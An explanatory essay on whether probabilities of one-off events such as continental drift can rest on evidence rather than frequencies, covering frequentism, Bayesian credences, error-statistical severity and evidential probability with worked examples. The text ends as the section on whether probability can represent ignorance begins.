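# Can the probability of a one-off event rest on strong evidence rather than repeated observation?

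## What is being asked when someone gives a probability to a one-off event?

A one-off event is an event with no true repetitions. The opening of the Atlantic Ocean was one; the next election and the pass of an asteroid near the Earth in 2032 are others. People attach probabilities to such events every day, and philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed over whether those numbers mean anything. Two statements show where the trouble starts:

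- This coin lands heads with probability 1/2.
- Africa and South America were once joined, with probability above 99%.

We can check the statement about the coin by tossing it a thousand times and counting, but we can't check the statement about the continents this way because there is only one Earth, with one history. We have no collection of Earths in which to count the ones where Africa and South America were joined, which raises the question of what the 99% is a percentage of.

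The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, where he uses an urn to explain the objection to them. If the urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the probability of drawing white is 40%, and with other contents it could well be 45.11782%. But someone who gave 45.11782% as the probability that people will land on Mars before 2050 would sound absurd, and it is fair to ask why 45% is any better. Frequentists, who define probability as relative frequency in a series of trials, say it is no better.

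Someone can doubt a probability without doubting the claim it is attached to. Alfred Wegener proposed the theory of continental drift in 1912, and its successor, plate tectonics, is uncontroversial in modern geology, as Fano and Macchia note in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*. A geologist can be quite sure that the continents moved and still have no idea what to make of a 99% probability that they did.

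### Three meanings of "probability"

Part of the difficulty is that people ordinarily use the word "probability" for three concepts without distinguishing them. The philosopher Alan Hájek separates them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002).

Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone believes. Hájek gives the example that, in light of the seismological and geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. Someone who disputes this would argue about the data and what follows from them.

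A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A geologist who is 80% sure that a well will strike oil has a credence of 0.8, and a colleague looking at the same survey may have a credence of 0.3. Frank Ramsey, who developed this view in the 1920s, proposed measuring credences through bets. In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (2023), the British judge Lord Leggatt imagines staking £4 to get back £10 if Manchester City win the league, which suggests a credence of at least 40%.

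Chance is a feature of the world and does not depend on what anyone believes. A radium atom in a piece of ore has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and it had the same probability before anyone knew radium existed.

People's credence in a claim can change separately from the evidence for it, and both can change while the facts stay the same. According to Fano and Macchia, only a few scientists in the middle of the twentieth century thought continental drift worth attention. Credences have since gone from very low to very high and the evidence has grown, but what the continents had actually done has not changed. Credence need not follow the evidence, however. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whom Hájek quotes, points out that there can be strong evidence against something of which everyone is irrationally certain.

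If the 99% is a credence, the statement is partly a report of the speaker's own confidence, and it is true whenever the speaker is that confident. The evidential reading, on which the 99% measures how strongly the data support the claim, is more interesting because the number then has to fit the data, but it is also more contested. John Maynard Keynes was an early champion of this idea, and Ramsey objected that he himself could not perceive these relations of support and that other people disagreed about them. Williamson believes in them but declines to give a definition that would show how to measure them.

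### Events that have happened and events that have not

On the usual view, the 99% cannot be a chance, because the event is over. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of someone finding their way through a labyrinth. Their chance of reaching the centre by noon rises and falls with each turn, but once they have arrived in time, it stays at 100%.

Lewis also argued that once an event has happened, its chance is 1. Eagle (2012) sets out the argument in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?* It relies on the principle that someone who knows that the chance of an outcome is x, and has no information that overrides the chance, should have credence x in the outcome. Lewis holds that no fact about the past overrides the chance. So someone who knows both that a past event happened and that its chance is now x should have credence x that it happened. But a person who knows that it happened has credence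 1, so x must be 1.

Carl Hoefer rejects the step about background information. Knowing that yesterday's fair coin landed tails overrides the chance, Hoefer says, so the principle does not apply and the chance of heads on that toss can still be 1/2. Eagle thinks this argument cannot settle the question, because each side's view of what knowledge overrides a chance already assumes its view of past chances, but he concludes on other grounds that our own past is not chancy. The dispute hardly matters for the continents, because even if Hoefer is right, a geologist weighing the rock record is trying to find out what happened, not what chance it once had of happening.

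Uncertainty about the past is much like any other uncertainty. Leggatt tosses two coins and hides them. Most people immediately say the probability that both landed heads is 25%. If they then glimpse one coin showing heads, they say 50%. The coins have not moved, but the probability has changed because it is evidential and the evidence is now different.

Future events may also be matters of chance, but not simply because they are in the future. The decay of an atom is pure chance as far as anyone knows. Whether a court will convict a defendant is uncertain partly because the outcome is really unpredictable and partly because outsiders lack some of the facts. Chance plays little part in whether an asteroid will hit, since gravity fixes its path very tightly and most of the doubt comes from imprecise measurements of its orbit. Lewis held that chances strictly between 0 and 1 cannot exist if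 the laws are deterministic, but Barry Loewer, among others, disagrees.

### The rules

Whichever concept of probability someone has in mind, the arithmetic is normally the same. Andrei Kolmogorov gave it its standard form in 1933. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, and a claim that must be true gets 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities, a rule called additivity. A fair die therefore has a probability of 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2 of showing an even number, and someone who gives a probability of 0.99 to the claim that the continents were once joined is committed to giving 0.01 to the claim that they never were.

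The probability of one claim given another, the conditional probability, is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above 0.

With the two hidden coins, the probability that both show heads, given that one particular coin does, is 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 50%. People reach this answer without help.

Reversing a conditional probability changes its value, often drastically. *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the philosopher James Joyce's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with US deaths in 2000. About 16.6 million of the Americans alive on 1 January were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died within the year, so the probability of dying given old age was about 8%. About 2.4 million Americans of all ages died, so the probability of old age given death was 57%. Someone investigating a past event can often say how probable a trace (a present-day effect from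 which people infer the event) would be if the event had happened, but wants to know how probable the event is given the trace.

Bayes' rule leads from one to the other, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, so that 10% is odds of 1:9. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H | E) equals P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is the claim and E is the evidence, and the same holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and shows that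 the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 10% probability that a tsunami once struck a stretch of coast. A drill core from a marsh behind the beach then turns out to contain a layer of sea sand. The geologist judges that the probability of such a layer being there is 0.9 if a tsunami struck and 0.01 if none did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 90:9, or 10:1. The probability is now 10/11, about 91%.

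The calculation needed three numbers, not a second tsunami, and its answer is only as good as those numbers. A colleague who used the same ratio of 90 but started at odds of 1:999 would finish at about 8%.

### Strong evidence with and without a number

Asking whether a one-off probability can rest on strong evidence combines two questions. The first is whether the evidence for a singular claim, a claim about one particular event or history, can be strong. The second is whether anyone can state that strength as a probability. One can answer yes to the first and no to the second, as an English court has done.

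In April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes, where an electrical engineer named Michael Nulty had been working alone. By the time the dispute reached the Court of Appeal, the two remaining explanations were that Nulty had dropped a cigarette end or that a disused cable, which someone had left live, had sparked. The cable theory required a rat to gnaw through unusually hard insulation, someone to move the bare section against metal during a power cut, and the circuit breaker then to stay on for over half an hour. In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, Toulson (2013) found the circumstantial evidence for the cigarette "compelling" and upheld the finding against Nulty. But he rejected a suggestion by the council's barrister that the court give each possible cause a percentage and see whether one passed 50%. He called percentages for past events "illusory"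 because a thing either has happened or has not, so it cannot have a 25% chance of having happened.

The first objection, "Either it has or it has not", counts against chances but not against evidential probabilities, as the hidden coins show. Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*, a protest from a University of Cambridge website, makes the same reply with the example of an unborn royal baby, whose sex was already fixed but not publicly known. The second objection, about illusory precision, is harder to answer. Leggatt, who thinks Toulson wrong on the general point, agrees with him here. Courts can often rank explanations and say that one is much more probable than another. But if a judge says 55%, the figure is largely personal belief, because no system of measurement assigns a number to the support that the evidence gives.

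Alexander answers that words are worse than numbers. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, and a space agency would want to act differently on the two. This seems right about communication, but it doesn't answer Leggatt's point, because a person can report a credence very exactly even if there is no exact degree of support for it to match.

You also can't tell from a probability how much evidence it rests on. Alexander gives 50% to heads both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Leggatt's example is a jar of 100 marbles, black and white in unknown proportion. A sample of 20 contains 13 black marbles, and a sample of 70 contains 40. He says that the larger sample makes a black majority less probable but gives a firmer basis for believing in it. The first claim is a mistake. If every possible number of black marbles is equally probable at the outset, the probability of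 a black majority is about 92% after the small sample and about 98% after the large one, even though the share of black marbles in the sample is lower. But he is right about the point he takes from Keynes, that new evidence may raise or lower a probability and either way the conclusion then rests on more evidence.

Some statisticians measure the strength of the evidence for a claim without giving the claim a probability. Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall as holding that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, and that scientists should report only that ratio. Assigning a probability to a hypothesis also requires a prior, which Royall calls "generally unknown and/or personal". In the marsh example, they would report the likelihood ratio of 90 but not the probability of 91%.

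Even the ratio of 90 depended on an assumed value for its denominator, the probability of finding the sand if there had been no tsunami. "No tsunami" covers storms, river floods and any causes nobody has thought of, which philosophers call the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that the probability of the evidence under the catch-all can almost never be worked out, so a posterior calculated over a list of known rivals is only an upper limit. At Milton Keynes, both sides had agreed from the start that the fire had three possible causes, but geologists have no such agreed list to start from.

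## Why have frequentists refused probabilities to single events?

Frequentists start from something people can count. John Venn, a Victorian logician, noticed that the average lifespan in a large group is quite predictable, even though nobody can tell how long one person will live. He took probability to be about this combination of disorder in single cases and order in large groups. Hájek reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Venn, after looking at the proportion of boys and girls among births, concluded that probability "is nothing but that proportion".

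Venn knew that people feel more or less confident about single events, but he saw no way for a partial belief to be correct. If someone fully believes that a penny will land heads, the toss shows whether they were right. If they half believe it, no result could match the belief, because a penny can't half land heads. He thought that someone who bets 5 to 1 against throwing a one with a die is behaving sensibly, but only because the same bet would break even over many throws. The subjective side of probability seemed to him "a mere appendage of the objective" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*).

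He did allow the long run to include different kinds of events. Someone might buy one annuity, insure one railway journey and enter one lottery in a lifetime. Together these purchases form a series, and a person who pays the right price each time should come out roughly even. But the right price for each still comes from counting similar cases, such as other annuities or other journeys. The opening of the Atlantic has no obvious similar cases to count.

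### Von Mises and the collective

The mathematician Richard von Mises turned the idea into a strict theory, which he developed from 1919 onwards. Its basic object is the collective, an infinite sequence of results that satisfies two axioms:

- Convergence: the relative frequency of each outcome approaches a fixed limit as the sequence goes on.
- Randomness: this limit is the same in every infinite subsequence that a place selection picks out. A place selection is a rule for deciding whether to count a trial, and it may use the results of earlier trials but not the result of that trial or any later one.

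The probability of an outcome is its limiting frequency in the collective. Suppose heads and tails alternate forever. The frequency of heads approaches 1/2, but a gambler who bets on heads only at the odd-numbered tosses wins every time, so the sequence is not a collective. The randomness axiom in effect rules out any successful betting system. It must limit which rules for choosing tosses count, because for any sequence some rule happens to pick out only the heads. Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland proved that suitable sequences exist for any countable list of rules, and Alonzo Church later proposed admitting only the rules that a computer could follow.

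On this definition, a probability always belongs to an outcome within a collective. An insurer can ask how often healthy 40-year-old men die before they turn 41. But von Mises wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one man, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know his health and way of life in detail.

Von Mises also refused, in his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth, because Napoleon's existence is an isolated fact and not one of a series of repeated observations. He wanted "probability" to have a precise sense, like "energy" in physics, that doesn't cover everything people mean by the word in conversation, so his refusal didn't express any doubt about Napoleon. By this standard, calling the 99% for the continents a probability misuses a technical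 term, however good the geological evidence is.

### Reichenbach's compromise

People still have to make decisions about single cases, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, also a frequentist, wanted to explain how frequencies could guide them. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, he considers a die that shows something other than six in 5/6 of throws. If asked about the next throw, we should answer "not six". We don't know that this is true, but we will be right 5/6 of the time if we always answer this way. He calls such an answer a posit, a statement we treat as true in the way we do when we bet. The frequency determines the posit's weight, and people can mean this weight when they talk about the probability of a single throw. Strictly, he says, the single throw has no probability, and the number is a "fictitious" property that we transfer to it from the class of throws.

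This allows more than von Mises does, though the number still has to come from a class. For scientific hypotheses, Reichenbach relies on Bayes' rule, and he thinks that all the probabilities in it ultimately rest on counting. In the tsunami example, the geologist would need to base the 10% prior on a frequency, perhaps the share of similar coasts that tsunamis have struck. Someone could collect that data, but it is much less clear what anyone would count to get a prior for continental drift.

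### The case for refusing

Two people who disagree about the share of 40-year-old men who die within a year can look at the records, and if both are wrong, they can correct their figures from next year's records. Single-event probabilities can't be corrected this way. Reichenbach points out that if someone gives an event a probability of 5/6 and it happens, this doesn't verify the number, since 5/6 was also compatible with the event not happening. Even the weaker claim that one event is more probable than another can't be verified by one observation of each. He also rejects strength of expectation as the meaning of probability, because optimists expect good things too strongly and pessimists not strongly enough. We use probabilities to say how strongly people ought to expect something, so the number can't just report how strongly they do.

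Frequentists also need almost no philosophical argument to justify the rules of probability. The share of die throws showing an even number is the sum of the shares showing two, four and six. It is much harder to show that a person's degrees of confidence ought to add up in the same way.

These are good reasons to prefer frequencies where they exist, but they don't show that a probability is only a frequency. That stronger claim is hard to defend in ordinary cases.

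### A coin tossed once

The simplest version of frequentism is finite frequentism, which defines the probability of an outcome as its relative frequency among the actual members of a finite group. Suppose someone makes a coin, tosses it once, gets heads and melts it down. The frequency of heads among its tosses is 1/1, so on this view its probability of heads was 1, however the coin was weighted. If they had melted it before tossing it, it would have had no probability of heads. Hájek objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a coin nobody has measured still has a diameter.

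Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, but similar problems remain when a coin is tossed more than once. Finite frequentists define a coin's probability of heads as the fraction of its actual tosses that land heads. A coin tossed exactly twice can then only have a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1, and any coin tossed an odd number of times must be biased, since it can't land heads on exactly half of its tosses. Even a fair coin tossed a million times has only about a 0.08% probability of landing heads exactly 500,000 times, so this definition would almost always count it as biased. We would normally say that the frequency is evidence about the coin's probability and may mislead us, as when a fair coin lands heads nine times out of ten. Finite frequentists can't say this, because they define the probability as the frequency.

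Finite frequentists also find probabilities where others would not. Hájek puts himself in a group with the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle on Santa Monica beach. Half the group is under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that Hájek has a 50% probability of being under seven feet.

Partly for such reasons, von Mises and others moved to what Hájek calls hypothetical frequentism, which defines a probability as the limit that the relative frequency would approach if the trials went on forever. The melted coin can again have a probability of 1/2, because we can imagine tossing it endlessly. But nobody will ever toss a coin endlessly, and a coin that never wears out might require different laws of nature. There may also be no fact about what the frequency would have been.

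The limit also depends on the order of the results. If we list the whole numbers in increasing order, the share of even ones approaches 1/2. If we list them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the share approaches 1/4, although the list contains the same numbers. We normally order coin tosses by time, but Hájek imagines tossing a coin on a train that shunts back and forth, so that the tosses' order from west to east differs from their order in time.

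The most damaging objection, I think most readers will find, concerns evidence.

Any finite run of results is compatible with any limit, because the sequence could continue in any way. Frequentists had recommended frequencies as public facts that data can correct, but a limit that nobody can observe is not such a fact. Hájek adds that if probabilities exist only in infinite collectives, then "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person or for any finite group, even one of a million people.

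Von Mises answered the complaint about infinity by pointing out that geometers work with infinite straight lines, although every line we meet has a finite length. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, develops a more careful version of this defence. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3 divided by its radius, so it approaches 0 as the sphere grows. There is no infinite sphere, but 0 is still a good approximation to the ratio for a very large one. Steeger argues that a limiting frequency can likewise approximately describe the fairly stable frequencies in long finite runs, and that we needn't believe in an endless run of tosses to use it this way.

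This seems to rescue much of what scientists do with frequencies, but it narrows the claim to probabilities that describe repeatable trials. Steeger wants to analyse only these, and leaves aside the weight of evidence in a courtroom or someone's confidence that it will rain tomorrow. A frequentist who accepts this limit has no grounds for calling such uses of "probability" meaningless, because the theory doesn't cover them.

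### One person's chance of reaching 80

Even when there are plenty of cases, someone has to decide which to count. Hájek asks for his own probability of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor. Suppose 55% of men, 65% of non-smokers and 75% of philosophy professors live to 80. All three figures can be correct, and he belongs to all three groups. This is the reference class problem. The frequency changes with the group, and the frequencies alone don't determine which group to use.

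One could keep adding facts about him until he is the only member of the group, but then the frequency is 0 or 1, as with the coin. Reichenbach therefore recommends using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This is sensible, and roughly what a doctor or an insurer does, but it makes the probability depend on which records people have kept. If a researcher publishes a new table for non-smoking professors, the probability changes even though nobody's health has changed, so it looks more like an evidential probability than a fact about the world.

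Sometimes there is no narrowest class. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith is English and has consumption. Neither group contains the other, and the figures are consistent with almost every English consumptive dying there or almost every one recovering. Venn noted that an insurance company could use either figure and still break even, as long as customers didn't start choosing the one that suited them. But he thought that the figures supported no conclusion about John Smith himself. He admitted that in practice people would go by the state of Smith's lungs and not his birthplace, but they would be using knowledge that isn't in either figure.

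Critics often treat the reference class problem as fatal to frequentism. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the rival accounts face it as well. Someone who asks how strongly the evidence supports his living to 80 must decide which facts about him are relevant, and it is hard to say what makes a fact relevant without already having some probabilities. Some accounts avoid the problem, such as the view that any credences are acceptable if they obey the rules of probability. Hájek objects that these accounts avoid it by being so uninformative that it is unclear why anyone should be guided by such probabilities.

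Doctors face the same difficulty. Jonathan Fuller has proposed that they treat a patient's probability as a credence. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should shape that credence. According to Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes predictions about many people at once, but they can't solve it for one individual.

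So the reference class problem is a poor reason to prefer a rival account to frequentism. But it does weaken frequentists' claim that their numbers come straight from the data, because the numbers always also depend on the choice of reference class.

### Error rates belong to the method

Most working statisticians who use frequentist methods follow the rule of attaching probabilities to procedures and not to particular conclusions, though they don't define probability through infinite collectives. The confidence interval is the best-known example of this rule.

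Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters and finds that 52% support a proposal, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 55%. The 95% means that if many pollsters drew such samples and calculated an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. This particular interval either contains the true figure or doesn't, and a frequentist gives no probability, 95% or otherwise, to the claim that it does.

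Von Mises gives a case in which the difference is obvious. In everyday terms, suppose someone cuts a rod of unknown length, at most one metre, at a random point and shows you the left-hand piece. In 90% of such cuts, the piece is at least a tenth of the rod, so if you always say that the rod is between one and ten times as long as the piece, you will be right 90% of the time. If the piece is 30 cm long, then by your rule the rod is between 30 cm and 3 metres long. This is certain, because you already knew that the rod was no longer than a metre. The method still has a 90% success rate, but all its failures occur with pieces shorter than 10 cm.

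Von Mises accepts Bayes' rule, but only when the prior is based on frequencies. If we know how often rods of each length turn up, he says, the rule gives a complete answer, and we need the confidence method only when we don't know this. He also shows that in many ordinary problems the two methods give nearly the same interval once the sample is large.

### Strong evidence without a probability

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on error rates. In her view, data are good evidence for a claim if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data fit the claim and the test would probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

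Improbable data count as evidence only against claims they conflict with. Mayo's blog post *A Highly Anomalous Event* describes how she twisted a knee while grabbing her luggage and ended up in an emergency room, unable to walk, within two hours of landing in San Francisco. No one would count this very unusual event as evidence against a theory in molecular biology, but it does count against the claim that she was immune to such mishaps.

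One of Mayo's examples of a severe test concerns her own weight. She weighs herself on several scales before and after a trip abroad, and all of them show a gain of a few pounds. The same scales give correct readings for objects whose weight she knows. They would be very unlikely to all show a gain if she hadn't gained weight. So she has strong evidence for a claim about a single case, without giving the claim a probability or looking up how often travellers put on weight.

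Her approach relies on repeating the test rather than the event. She took the trip only once, but people use scales repeatedly and can find out how often the readings are wrong. This makes her approach far more promising for one-off events than von Mises's theory. It works best, though, when the test's past results are known, and a geologist reading a unique set of rocks may have to judge the error rate less formally.

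Severity isn't a probability. If the scales are broken, "she gained weight" and "she did not" have both been poorly tested, so neither has much support, even though their probabilities would have to add up to 1.

Bayesians such as Colin Howson object that Mayo leaves out base rates, meaning how common something is before anyone looks at the test result. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people, the test is positive for all 100 who have the disease and for 4,995 of the 99,900 who don't. Only 100 of the 5,095 positive results, or about 2%, are correct. Yet for anyone who tests positive, the claim "this person has the disease" has passed a test that it would have failed 95% of the time if it were false. It seems strange to call this good evidence when the claim is probably wrong.

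Mayo replies with the example of Isaac, a student who does very well in a demanding set of tests of readiness for college. Suppose that Isaac comes from a town where only 1 student in 1,000 is ready. With the same error rates as before, the Bayesian calculation gives him a 2% probability of being ready. Mayo objects that 1 in 1,000 is the probability of drawing a ready student at random from the town, and it doesn't follow that the hypothesis that Isaac is ready has that probability. She also thinks the calculation misjudges what Isaac's own results show, because it makes the same scores count for much less than they would for a student from a town where most people are ready. She accepts such calculations for screening, where the aim is to know how many of the positive results will be correct.

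Her reply is convincing about what the scores show but less convincing about what to do next. The scores favour readiness by a likelihood ratio of 20, and the base rate doesn't change that. But a doctor who treated everyone with a positive result would treat about 50 healthy people for every sick one, and a patient who knew only the test result and the base rate would be foolish to ignore this. Even von Mises would use Bayes' rule here, at least for the group who test positive as a whole, because the prior is a real frequency.

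In the case of continental drift, nobody can count how many Earth-like planets have had an ocean like the Atlantic open up, so there is no base rate for Mayo to ignore. A Bayesian will still ask for a prior, but will have to base it on something other than a frequency.

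## What else could the probability of a single event be?

The probability of a single event could also be a person's credence, the support that the evidence gives, or a chance in the world itself. Frequentists can say what count would show a probability to be wrong, so anyone who holds one of these other views has to explain what would make 99% the right figure for the continents and 60% a wrong one.

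### Credence and the bookmaker

Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed the view that probability is credence. Ramsey didn't want to measure a credence by how strongly someone feels about a claim, because people have hardly any feelings about the things they are surest of. Gillies gives an example in *The subjective theory*: someone who cuts a slice of bread is very confident that it won't poison them, but feels nothing in particular about it. Credences show in what people do. Ramsey thought we are in a sense betting all our lives, for example on a train running whenever we go to the station, so he and de Finetti measured credences through bets.

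In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks Mr B for a number q, his credence in some event. She then chooses a stake S, and he pays her q × S in return for S if the event happens. She may make S negative, which reverses the bet. Because Mr B doesn't know which side of the bet he will be on, he has no reason to name a number that is too high or too low. A share dealer is in the same position if you ask for a price without saying whether you want to buy or sell.

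Suppose a geologist has a credence of 0.7 that a tsunami once struck a stretch of coast and 0.4 that none ever did. She should be willing to pay £70 for a bet that returns £100 if one struck, and £40 for a bet that returns £100 if none did. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so she spends £110, gets £100 back and loses £10 whether or not a tsunami struck. If her credences were 0.5 and 0.3, a bookmaker could buy both bets from her for £80 and collect £100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and she can avoid one in this case only if her two credences add up to 1.

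The rule for conditional probabilities, which leads to Bayes' rule, has a similar defence. Imagine someone with a credence of 0.5 that the government will call an election this year, 0.6 that it would win if it did, and only 0.2 that it will both call one and win. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. A bookmaker can offer this person three bets at their own prices:

| Outcome | Sells, for £20, a bet paying £100 if the government calls an election and wins | Buys, for £60, a bet paying £100 if it wins, with a refund if there is no election | Buys, for £30, a bet paying £60 if it calls an election | Total |
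|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election, government wins | −£80 | +£40 | +£30 | −£10 |
| Election, government loses | +£20 | −£60 | +£30 | −£10 |
| No election | +£20 | £0 | −£30 | −£10 |

The Ramsey–de Finetti theorem generalises this. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone if and only if their credences break the rules of probability. If their credences obey the rules, the bookmaker's average gain, weighted by those credences, is always zero, so the bookmaker can't profit in every possible outcome.

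The betting argument faces well-known objections. People can refuse to bet, or name one price for buying a bet and another for selling it. A large bet on sleeping well tonight may keep the bettor awake. A bet on whether the continents were once joined would be hard to settle, since nobody can go back and look. Many Bayesians therefore talk only about the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would bet. Hájek has also pointed out that if someone's credences break the rules of probability, some bets they consider fair will guarantee them a loss but others will guarantee them a profit, and it isn't obvious why the possible loss should count for more.

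James Joyce defends the rules without mentioning money. We can measure how far the geologist's credences are from the truth by counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, then squaring the gap between each credence and that value and adding the squares. Her credences are 0.7 that a tsunami struck and 0.4 that none did, so her total is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 if one struck and 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85 if none did. If she lowered both credences by 0.05, to 0.65 and 0.35, the totals would be 0.245 and 0.845. She would be closer to the truth either way, and she can work this out without knowing anything about the coast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce proved that anyone whose credences break the rules could switch to others that are closer to the truth whatever happened, for any measure of distance that meets certain conditions.

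Both arguments support keeping credences consistent with each other, but neither connects them to evidence. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from someone who gives 99% to the claim that the continents have never moved, as long as that person gives 1% to the claim that the continents have moved. De Finetti required people to change their credences by Bayes' rule when they learned something, but he left them free to choose their starting credences, including how probable they thought a given rock formation would be on each hypothesis. With suitable choices, a person could study the whole geological record and still give 99% to the claim that the continents have never moved.

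De Finetti thought that people with the same evidence could disagree without anyone being at fault. But he used to ask his students for their credences about Italian football results, and Gillies reports that he also invited the porter, who nearly always did best. The porter knew more about football than anyone else there. The students' credences could all have been consistent, so consistency can't explain why the porter's were better.

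Ramsey did look for something more than consistency. He asked what credence would be best for a person who always infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, and answered that it would be the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This connects the credence to the world through a frequency, but there is no such proportion for the opening of the Atlantic.

The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2011), thinks the whole approach changes the subject. People wanted to know whether an observation was good evidence for a hypothesis, but Ramsey and de Finetti asked what a person believes and how that person should then act. Norton finds this sensible at a racetrack but strained when the question is whether the motions of the galaxies are evidence that the universe will suffer a "heat death" billions of years from now.

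### The support that evidence gives

If the 99% measures how strongly the data support the claim, people can get it wrong however consistent they are, and the outcome alone doesn't show whether they have. In *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, the physicist D. M. Appleby gives the example of Alice, who buys one of a million lottery tickets and wins, though she could not reasonably have expected to. Appleby holds that a probability is about what it is reasonable to expect, so her win does not refute the figure of one in a million.

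We then need a way to work out what is reasonable. One old method is the principle of indifference, which Keynes named but criticised. According to this principle, we should give several possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. If a prize is hidden behind one of three doors and we have no reason to favour any door, each has a probability of 1/3.

Treating possibilities as equally likely gives conflicting answers when there is more than one natural way to divide them up. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about it. If we treat equal ranges of length as equally likely, the probability that the next cube has sides shorter than half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of less than a quarter of a square foot, so if we treat equal ranges of area as equally likely, the probability is 1/4. It also has a volume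 of less than an eighth of a cubic foot, so treating equal ranges of volume as equally likely gives 1/8. We have no more reason to use length than area or volume, and the same event can't have all three probabilities.

Objective Bayesians, who hold that the evidence largely determines which credences are rational, have tried to repair the principle. The physicist E. T. Jaynes required that we assign the same probabilities in any two problems about which we have the same knowledge. Sometimes only one set of probabilities meets this requirement. He also recommended choosing the set with the greatest entropy among those that fit what we know. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the probability is spread.

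The philosopher Jon Williamson holds the related view that credences should fit the evidence and otherwise be as even as possible. If records show that 60% of fires in a certain kind of building are electrical, and an investigator can't distinguish between the two other possible causes, the investigator should give the three causes 60%, 20% and 20%. But if one of the other causes is a dropped cigarette, and the investigator counts cigarettes dropped by staff and by visitors as separate causes, the remaining 40% is split evenly three ways. The probability that a cigarette caused the fire then rises from 20% to about 27%, although nobody has learned anything new about the fire.

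Keynes thought people could often directly perceive how strongly one claim supports another. Ramsey found it odd that nobody could do this in the simplest cases, since no one claims to know what probability "This is red" gives to "That is blue".

Rudolf Carnap hoped to calculate the support instead. Suppose a geologist plans to take three drill cores from a marsh. Each may or may not contain sea sand, so there are eight possible results. Carnap's first idea was to give each result a probability of 1/8. But then, even if the first two cores contain sand, the probability of sand in the third is still 1/2, and the geologist learns nothing from experience. He therefore gave equal probabilities to the possible numbers of sandy cores. None, one, two and three get 1/4 each, and the 1/4 for two sandy cores is split equally among the three ways of getting two. The probability of sand in both the first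 and third cores is now 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. Dividing this by 1/2, the probability of sand in the first, gives 2/3, so finding sand in the first core raises the probability of sand in the third from 1/2 to 2/3.

This looks much more like good scientific practice, but Norton points out that the improvement comes from Carnap's assumption that the cores tend to resemble each other, not from the rules of probability. Carnap later described a range of methods that differ in a number, λ, which controls how slowly observations override an initial even split. Suppose there are three possible types of core and the first ten are all of one type. The probability that the next one matches is 11/13, or about 85%, if λ is 3, but only 50% if λ is 30, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either value.

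### Can a probability represent ignorance?

Norton draws a more radical conclusion from these failures. He thinks the principle of indifference is obviously right, and that we should give up the assumption that probabilities can represent every state of evidence.

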